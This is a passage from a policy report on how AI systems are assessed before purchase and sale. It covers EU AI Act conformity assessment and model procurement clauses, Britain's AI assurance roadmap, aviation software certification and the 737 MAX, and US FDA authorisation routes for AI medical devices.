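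The dispute could still affect the evidence that agencies receive. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the appeals court read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act broadly, and that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. They may also become more guarded in their acceptable use policies, the first document that agencies are to request under M-26-04. A supplier that believes its model is too unreliable to select military targets would normally say so there, but now has some reason to be vaguer.

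## European and British rules for buying and assessing AI

US agencies set most of their demands for evidence in contracts. The European Union sets its demands in a law, the AI Act, which binds every company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, whoever the customer is. Britain has no equivalent law. Its government is trying to grow a market for independent AI assessments and expects customers to pay for them.

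### From risk assessment to sale under the AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recognising faces, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and AI can be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product those laws cover, such as a lift. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and clarified that a feature used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety function unless its failure would endanger someone.

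The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must first identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand. It then compiles a technical file on the design, the training data and the test results. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

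The system then undergoes a conformity assessment to show whether it meets the Act's requirements. If it does, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for that claim, and adds the CE mark. After the sale, the provider must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. The European Commission must publish a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

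Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical file, and checks that it developed the system as the file describes. Other systems need a notified body, a third-party assessor designated by a national authority. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the 2026 amendments.

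| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including jobs, education and public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
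| AI in products under Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The provider can normally choose its notified body, so it could look for a lenient one. But if a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities requires assessment by a notified body, a public regulator takes on that role and the provider has no choice.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Considering capacity seems sensible given CMMC's shortage of assessors.

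A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, much as a supplier is under the GSA clause.

### Why the missing standards matter

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or test method. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European Ombudsman investigated how the EU develops these standards for AI. By the Commission's account, which the Ombudsman sets out, the Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

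A system that meets the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means regulators treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may use another method but must then justify it. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping creates no presumption that a system is accurate.

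The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies then missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. Providers could rely on it for a presumption of conformity only from 14 October, after its reference appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development in October. A provider can therefore follow a harmonised standard on how to organise its testing, but has none that covers how accurate its product should be or how to measure accuracy.

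The gap also affects who assesses a system. A biometrics provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute Commission specifications, that cover the requirements for the system itself. If neither exists by December 2027, an outside body will have to assess every new biometric system.

The EU cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official statement on the deal, describes the new dates as a "fixed timeline", so the duties should apply even if the remaining standards are not ready.

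### What the model clauses give a public buyer

Public buyers can put similar duties into a contract before those dates, and the Commission provides model clauses for doing so. Naves (2023), the lawyer who adapted them, writes in *Draft EU Clauses* that they grew out of contract terms the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The current versions date from 2025. One is for high-risk systems, and a lighter one is for other systems that could still cause harm.

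The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) copy much of the Act, including the provider's self-assessment. They also give the buyer a right to audit the supplier once a year and in connection with any substantial modification. The supplier must let auditors visit its premises and interview its staff. If the auditors find problems and the supplier doesn't fix them within a reasonable period, it is in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

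The buyer chooses and pays the auditor, which avoids the conflict of interest under AIUC-1 and CMMC. But having to pay also gives a buyer with a tight budget a reason never to order an audit. The buyer normally also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time. Suppose the auditor charges €60,000 and the supplier €15,000. If the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations, the buyer doesn't have to pay the supplier's €15,000 but still pays the auditor's €60,000.

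The lighter version is much weaker. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells notes that the 2023 text had no default terms on quality management, conformity assessment, corrective action or audits. He considers the 2025 update very minor. A buyer that starts from the lighter version therefore has to identify and add the missing terms.

There is little evidence on how the clauses work in practice. The Commission offered the 2023 version for voluntary pilots but does not appear to have published any results or the number of public bodies that have used either version.

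### A city buys a benefits-screening system

Suppose a city wants software that flags doubtful benefit applications for a caseworker. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the high-risk fields, and the supplier can assess such a system itself.

| | What the AI Act requires | What the high-risk clauses add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The supplier tests against its own thresholds | The city can ask for tests in its own environment and set the required accuracy |
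| Documents | The city gets instructions for use; regulators can see the technical file | The city gets the technical file too |
| Outside check | None before sale | The city can audit every year |
| Logs | The supplier keeps those it controls for at least six months | The supplier keeps them for the whole contract, then hands them over |
| Explaining decisions | The city must explain the system's role to affected people who ask | The supplier must help (optional clause) |
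| Effect on rights | The city must assess this before first use | The supplier must cooperate (optional clause) |
| Substantial changes | The supplier repeats its own assessment | The city gets updated documents and can order another audit |

If the city signs in March 2027, the contract will be the only source of most of these duties for the first nine months.

The city still has to decide how accurate the system must be. The annex on accuracy contains a single instruction, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy", and Sanchez-Graells calls the related article "an empty shell". He expects most buyers to cite standards or let suppliers propose the figures, which would largely leave suppliers to set their own requirements.

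An inexperienced buyer could easily choose a bad target. If the city asked for 95 per cent accuracy, software that never flagged anyone would pass, because 19,000 of the 20,000 applicants are eligible. The city would do better to set two requirements, such as catching at least 600 of the 1,000 ineligible applications and flagging no more than 2 per cent of eligible people, or 380 a year.

Software that meets the overall limit could still make far more errors for one group than for others. Suppose 1,000 of the eligible applicants have foreign documents, and the software wrongly flags 150 of them, or 15 per cent. If it wrongly flags only 230 of the other 18,000, it meets the overall limit exactly. The technical file should show the difference, because the clauses require it to state accuracy for the specific groups on which the city will use the system. The city could then set a limit for each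 group.

The figure also matters when the supplier changes the software. Suppose an update doubles the wrongful flags to 760 a year. Under the clauses, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance with the contract or alters the system's purpose. If the contract sets a 2 per cent limit, the update is clearly a breach. If the city left the annex blank, the supplier could argue that the system is still "appropriately" accurate and that nothing substantial has changed. The clauses don't require advance notice of an update, so the city might want to adopt GSA's 30-day comparison of old and new versions.

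If the supplier depends on another company's foundation model, the amended Act requires a written agreement between the two that gives the supplier the information and technical access it needs to comply. If the city itself adapted a general chatbot to screen applications, it could become the provider and take on the supplier's duties. If the chatbot's developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to help the city comply.

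An eligible person refused because of a wrongful flag bears the first loss, at least until an appeal succeeds. The clauses protect the city against third-party claims over matters such as intellectual property and data protection, but leave liability in general to the main contract. According to Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the EU has also dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive, which aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

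### Britain's plan for an assessment market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and suggests it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of the market, which also includes companies that sell tools and advice.

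The government admits that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. It also identifies several obstacles to better assessments.

Skilled assessors are in short supply. An auditor needs to understand machine learning, law and the customer's field, and few people know all three. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance companies rely on training their own staff because outside courses are expensive or not practical enough.

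Companies are also reluctant to give assessors information, partly to protect trade secrets. An assessor checking software that ranks job applicants can confirm from documents that the supplier has a policy on bias. To test whether applicants' names affect the rankings, the assessor needs access to the software, and could then submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The roadmap mentions secure environments, which the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, as a way to allow such tests without handing over the model.

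Technical standards for AI and its assessors are still incomplete. Without them, two competent assessors could test the same software differently and reach opposite conclusions, leaving the employer with no good way to choose between them.

The government considered certifying assessment methods or accrediting assessment companies, but judged the market too immature for either to work well yet. It chose to start by developing an AI assurance profession, with a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually certification for individuals. This is a reasonable first step, but a qualified assessor can still carry out a superficial assessment if the customer pays for only two days' work. Certification of AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

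### Progress by late 2026

The government's promised consortium to develop the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. According to *One year on* (2026), an event notice from the technology trade association techUK, the code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information assessors need were still being developed in September.

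The clearest result so far is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement standards. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports £10.5 million of government funding and describes the centre as a central pillar of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The whole fund was to be £11 million, which may leave little for anyone else. The government had planned to open the fund to applicants in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing its priorities "as it opens for applications".

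In its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, the energy regulator Ofgem has asked for views on good-practice guidance. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Accreditation would at least give buyers a way to check those certifiers.

British government buyers have a simpler tool, a procurement policy note on AI. The Cabinet Office issued it in 2024 as PPN 02/24 and replaced it with PPN 017 in 2025. The note suggests questions that departments can ask bidders, including whether they used AI to write the bid and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Buyers do not score the answer about writing the bid.

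A consultancy that planned to draft a report with a chatbot would disclose this in its answer to the second question. GSA's final clause usually doesn't cover that case. But the answer is only a self-attestation, so the department still has to ask for test results.

### A duty on every seller or a term in one contract

A law helps buyers who don't know what to ask for. Suppose a company sells benefits software to 200 cities. Under the AI Act, the company has to test the software and compile a technical file once, which helps all 200 cities, including those with no AI specialists. If the company breaks the rules, regulators can fine it or take the software off the market, whereas a city can enforce only its own contract.

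If cities rely on contracts alone, each has to negotiate its own terms, and a small city may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. If all 200 cities used their audit rights every year at €60,000 each, they would spend €12 million, largely on repeating the same work. The right to publish an audit's conclusions could help, since one thorough audit might serve them all, but each city would then prefer to wait for another to pay. A joint audit, with the €60,000 split equally, would cost each city €300.

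Contracts have advantages too. A city can set a precise limit on wrongful flags in a contract, which lawmakers could hardly do for every system in Annex III. Contract terms also apply as soon as both sides sign, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

For benefits software, the right to audit is probably the most valuable thing a contract adds, because the law does not require an independent examination before sale. Sanchez-Graells thinks contracts are the wrong tool for regulating AI and wants an independent authority to approve public purchases and certify the standards behind them. That would help cities with little expertise, but the authority would need the same scarce assessors that Britain is struggling to train.

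### Can private demand build the market?

Riedenstein argues that insurers could raise safety standards without meaning to. If they stop covering AI, companies that want cover will need evidence that their systems are safe, so they will pay for testing and audits. The association techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* that investors already require such evidence, that insurers take it into account, and that procurement teams are starting to put AI governance into contracts. Its members include companies that sell assurance, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong.

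The British market gives this argument some support, since it passed £1 billion without a general AI law and is larger, relative to the economy, than the US, German and French markets. Germany and France come under the AI Act, but none of the Act's high-risk duties applied in 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence of what a law can do. British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU will also have to follow the Act, which will create some of Britain's future demand.

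The bigger problem is that spending does not guarantee good assessments. Despite that growth, the government could not find a single AI assurance certification from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and customers still can't easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. The roadmap also describes market incentives to invest in new assessment methods as weak. Insurers have not filled the gap so far, because many in the US have excluded AI from their policies instead. Riedenstein accepts that insurers cannot entirely replace regulators, and reports a warning from Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, that if insurers take the lead, small European companies might find cover too expensive and give up on AI.

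The EU's experience suggests that a law doesn't necessarily create a market for independent assessors. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act can assess those systems themselves, so the Act will create demand for outside assessors mainly in biometrics and in products that already needed them. The Act may still help the British market indirectly, because assessors in Britain and the EU could use the same technical standards once Europe's standards bodies finish them.

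## Aviation certification and machine learning

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a public regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has certified its design, whereas most suppliers of high-risk software under the EU's AI Act will assess their own products. The regulator asks for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. This approach has worked well for conventional software, but much of the evidence it relies on doesn't exist for a neural network.

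### How severity sets the evidence

Engineers list the ways each system on an aircraft could fail and put each failure in one of five classes. The class determines how often the failure may occur and, if software could cause it, the software's assurance level, from A to E. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that both regulators accept, sets objectives for each level, such as checking that tests cover every requirement.

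| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C | 62 |
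| Minor | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each failure about once per billion flight hours.

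The target applies to the failure, whatever its cause, and DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to the software itself. Its Level A requirements reflect a judgement about how much care is enough. For 30 of the 71 Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it, but the checker can be a colleague at the same company.

### One requirement from hazard to test

Ground spoilers are wing panels that rise after landing to destroy lift. Raising them all in flight could bring the aircraft down, so engineers would class that failure as catastrophic. Suppose they write a requirement that the software shall raise the spoilers only if the left wheels are on the ground, the right wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. A programmer implements this as a single decision in the code and records which requirement it serves. A tester then derives four tests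 from the requirement.

| Test | Left wheels on ground | Right wheels on ground | Levers at idle | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spoilers rise |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Spoilers stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Spoilers stay down |

The programmer might write "left or right" by mistake instead of "left and right". At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, and test 1 does this alone. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. The faulty program passes both tests. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes all four. The faulty program fails test 3 because it raises the spoilers while the left wheels are in the air. A careful tester would probably run all four tests at any level, but only level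 A's coverage rule requires them.

A coverage tool records which parts of the code ran during the tests. If some part never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements. An auditor can follow the records from a hazard to the requirement, the code, the test and the result, or work back from a line of code to the reason for it.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under this standard. That record depends on what counts as a software failure, because code that correctly implements a bad requirement passes every check. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight-control software was not designed to handle a particular pattern of false sensor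 readings.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers must run the system for long enough that one failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

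e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. A single failure would mean that more hours were needed, and after any significant change to the software the earlier hours might no longer count.

A flight-test programme of 3,000 hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 hours, a limit a million times higher than the target. Simulation could provide enough hours in about three and a half years if 10,000 computers each simulated flights at ten times normal speed. But simulated flights contain only the conditions engineers thought to include, and a failure this rare may well come from a condition they missed.

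### What redundancy and discipline assume

Redundancy lets engineers combine parts they can test. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, which 300,000 hours of testing could confirm. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion.

The calculation depends heavily on the two computers failing independently. If 1 per cent of failures affect both computers, the rate of double failures rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Using different programs helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Different versions failed on the same test far more often than they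 would have by chance, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

Disciplined development is meant to remove the mistakes that redundancy can't protect against. This approach assumes that the written requirements are correct and complete, and that following the 71 objectives leaves very few serious errors in the code. Decades of safe flying support the second assumption, but nobody has measured how much each objective contributes.

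### Where a neural network breaks the method

Suppose a company wants a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images. Engineers can require the network to detect any aircraft within two miles, but they cannot specify which patterns of pixels count as an aircraft. The network learns those patterns from training images. These images in effect become part of the requirement, and nobody can check them for completeness as they would check a page of text.

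In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, describe how the later steps then fail. An auditor can't trace a requirement to the numbers inside the network, because no individual number has a meaning people can read. Coverage records become almost worthless because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single picture can produce 100 per cent coverage even if the network misses the aircraft in it.

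Developers can still measure how often the network is wrong, as the insurers of performance guarantees do, but the same statistical limit applies. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that one company flew over 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a detection system. Even if the company had used them all for testing instead and the system had missed none, the true miss rate could still have been about one in 5,700.

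Redundancy is also harder to use, because two networks trained on similar pictures may both miss a white aircraft against a white cloud. At the 2025 industry panel that Evans covered, an engineer from the air-taxi company Joby said that networks should operate inside guardrails that detect a fault, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. This works well when conventional code can recognise a bad answer, such as a recommended altitude above the aircraft's limit. But if the camera system reports an empty sky, the guardrail needs another source of data, such as radar, to check the report.

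### What the regulators accept so far

Both regulators have started with less critical uses, which makes sense because testing can provide useful evidence at those levels. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test rigs could complete in about four months.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins chose a small project, a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, mainly to find out how certification would work. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so bad advice would have little effect on safety. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. After more than a year, the two agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for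 Collins, say the FAA did not relax its assurance requirements for the network. The project shows that the existing process can handle a small network in a minor role, but it provides little evidence about level A.

EASA wants general standards in place first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only neural networks that finish learning before they enter service and have an assurance level below A and B. Developers must show that the training data suit the intended conditions, test the model on separate data, and put a numerical bound on how much worse it might perform on new inputs. They must also record enough data in service for investigators to reconstruct an accident.

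In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that adapt the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. EASA is developing its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026 it published a draft concept paper that extends to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with little or no human supervision.

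In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. This concern also applies to the cruising-altitude case, since a pilot who has seen 500 sensible recommendations may not check the next one carefully.

The two regulators are also helping to write a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first edition will cover only networks that do not learn in service, at level C or below, according to committee slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee missed its June 2026 publication target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December. Worked examples of its use are due in mid-2027.

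The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft focuses on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model behaves. It wants figures for the model's expected error, the confidence in that estimate, and how far the output moves when an input changes slightly. The same disagreement exists over whether AI certification standards should require a process or a score. Aviation has relied on process for software because scores cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. For a level C or D network, where scores can come much closer to the target, the FAA's preference seems right.

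In a technical report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues try a third approach on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. The developer argues from stated premises that the system is safe, instead of following a fixed list of objectives. This suits unusual designs better than a checklist, but regulators need more expertise to judge each argument on its merits.

Approvals have taken longer than developers hoped. Daedalean, a Swiss company, applied in December 2021 to certify a level C network that detects other aircraft, and planned to finish in 2023. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected EASA to grant its first approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of that year. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a runway-overrun warning system might be approved first, followed by a traffic-detection system.

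Updates are another problem. Developers freeze a network before installation, so the same input always gives the same output. If they later move it to different hardware, EASA wants an analysis of which checks to repeat. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so its old test results may no longer apply. Joby's engineer hopes for periodic updates without full recertification, which medical-device regulators already allow under approved change plans. A chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months would be very hard to certify under the present system.

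### What computer-checked proofs can cover

A mathematical proof avoids the 340,000-year problem because it covers every possible input instead of a sample. A program with 40 on/off inputs has about a trillion input combinations, far more than testers would normally try. A proof could show that the program never raises the spoilers with a wheel in the air, whatever the combination. A supplement to DO-178C already lets developers use proofs in place of some tests.

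Formal proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This fits EASA's position that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

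Proofs that are easy to produce could make the conventional code around a network much safer. They could show that the camera software never crashes, that it passes each picture to the network intact, and that a guardrail always rejects an altitude above the limit. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. "If the picture contains an aircraft, the network reports it" is not exact, because nobody has defined an aircraft in terms of pixels.

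Mathematicians can prove some narrower facts about a network, such as that a slight change in brightness won't alter its answer for a particular picture, but that answer might still be wrong. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as one that recommends altitudes, a proof might cover every input and rule out dangerous recommendations, but it would not show that the recommendations were good.

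### Delegated assurance and the 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays their salaries. With the Boeing 737 MAX, this arrangement failed at the first step, when Boeing judged how serious a failure would be.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Its simulator tests did not reproduce the false warnings that a broken sensor would also set off. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time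 it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change.

A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor, because the rules do not allow any single failure, however unlikely, to cause a catastrophe. The lower rating it received allowed the design. In October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The software met its requirements in both accidents, which killed 346 people.

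Delegation was only one cause, but it made the mistake harder to catch. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix. The agency made its own serious mistake by letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

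Boeing eventually bore most of the financial loss. Its 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department came to $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The prospect of such losses had not prevented the error, perhaps because the people who made the rating believed it.

Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. This review targets the right step, since every later check depends on the severity rating. The FAA still faces pressure to move quickly. The US transport secretary was calling for faster approvals while the agency held back the MAX 10 over a software problem, according to a German trade report, *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*. *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After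 FMS Review* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA then decided the problem posed no safety risk and resumed certification.

### What insurers and airlines ask for

Aircraft insurers mostly rely on the regulator to judge the design and concentrate on how the owner uses the aircraft. A policy typically requires a valid airworthiness certificate, maintenance records and qualified pilots. For a private jet, an insurer might require pilots to have 1,000 flying hours, including 100 in that type of aircraft, and to complete simulator training every year. No regulator has judged the design of most AI products, so their insurers have to assess the design as well as the use.

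Lenders and leasing companies insist on insurance, which gives insurers a great deal of leverage. On 11 September 2001, the US government grounded flights for security reasons. Insurers then gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cut cover for war and terrorism. Governments provided their own cover before the notice ran out, and without it many airlines would probably have had to stop flying. Trout and colleagues somewhat overstate this when they write that the collapse of terrorism insurance grounded aviation after the attacks.

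Airlines also check one another. The International Air Transport Association requires its members to pass an operational safety audit, normally every two years, and many airlines ask a partner for the same audit before selling seats on its flights. One audit can therefore satisfy many partners, much as FedRAMP lets US agencies reuse one assessment.

When airlines buy aircraft, they negotiate guarantees on matters such as fuel use and reliability. These terms can work against safety. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to require simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. The discount would have been worth $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. An AI buyer that demands a penalty for any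 loss of speed or any extra staff training could create the same incentive.

### How confidential reports feed the rules

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

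The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 in response to that failure. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names and send alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. The FAA might correct a chart, change a procedure or issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or modify an aircraft. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

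The reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them. They also don't force anyone to act. In November 2018, between the two crashes, a 737 MAX captain reported through the system that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the model stayed in service for another four months.

Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents, run by NIST. The database would be easier to copy than the incentive to report. Pilots report partly to avoid a penalty from the FAA, but few US companies face a regulator's penalty when their chatbot makes a mistake. They worry more about lawsuits, so reports to an AI database would probably need legal protection. Insurers could help by promising not to raise a company's premium because of an incident it reported, provided the incident led to no claim.

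## Evidence for medical devices and medical care

Medical regulators have far more experience with machine learning than aviation regulators do. By September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, most of which analyse scans and other images. Many reached the market without published evidence that they helped patients, so hospitals and health insurers often ask for more evidence before they pay.

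### Three routes to the US market

A manufacturer's route to FDA authorization depends on how risky its device is and whether a similar one is already on sale, not on whether the device uses AI. The table shows the evidence required for each route and the number of AI devices on the FDA's list that took it, as counted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026).

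| Route | When it applies | Evidence | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on sale | Tests showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one, usually without a new clinical trial | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | Tests of the device itself, often including a clinical study | 40 (2.5%) |
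| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials | 21 (1.3%) |

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same figures and lists 1,230 of the 1,614 devices under radiology. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds AI devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and some summaries appear late.

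Under the 510(k) route, the maker compares its device with an older one, known as the predicate. The maker of software that finds lung tumours might test it on 500 stored scans and show that it does about as well as the predicate. Standards could slip over a series of such comparisons. If the first product caught 95 per cent of tumours and each later one caught 2 percentage points fewer than its own predicate, the sixth would catch only 85 per cent. FDA reviewers would probably object before then, but the legal comparison is only with the immediate predicate.

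The De Novo route can prevent this, because the FDA sets rules for the new type of device that later devices of that type must also follow. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and it was right for about 87 per cent of those with the disease and 90 per cent of those without. The FDA then required clinical performance data from similar products. EyeArt, a competitor, was cleared through the 510(k) route two years later with its own prospective trial.

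Premarket approval requires the most evidence and also gives the maker some legal protection. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law, whereas 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. Makers that had to provide the most evidence therefore bear less of the loss if a patient is injured, and the patient may bear more.

### What evidence AI devices had

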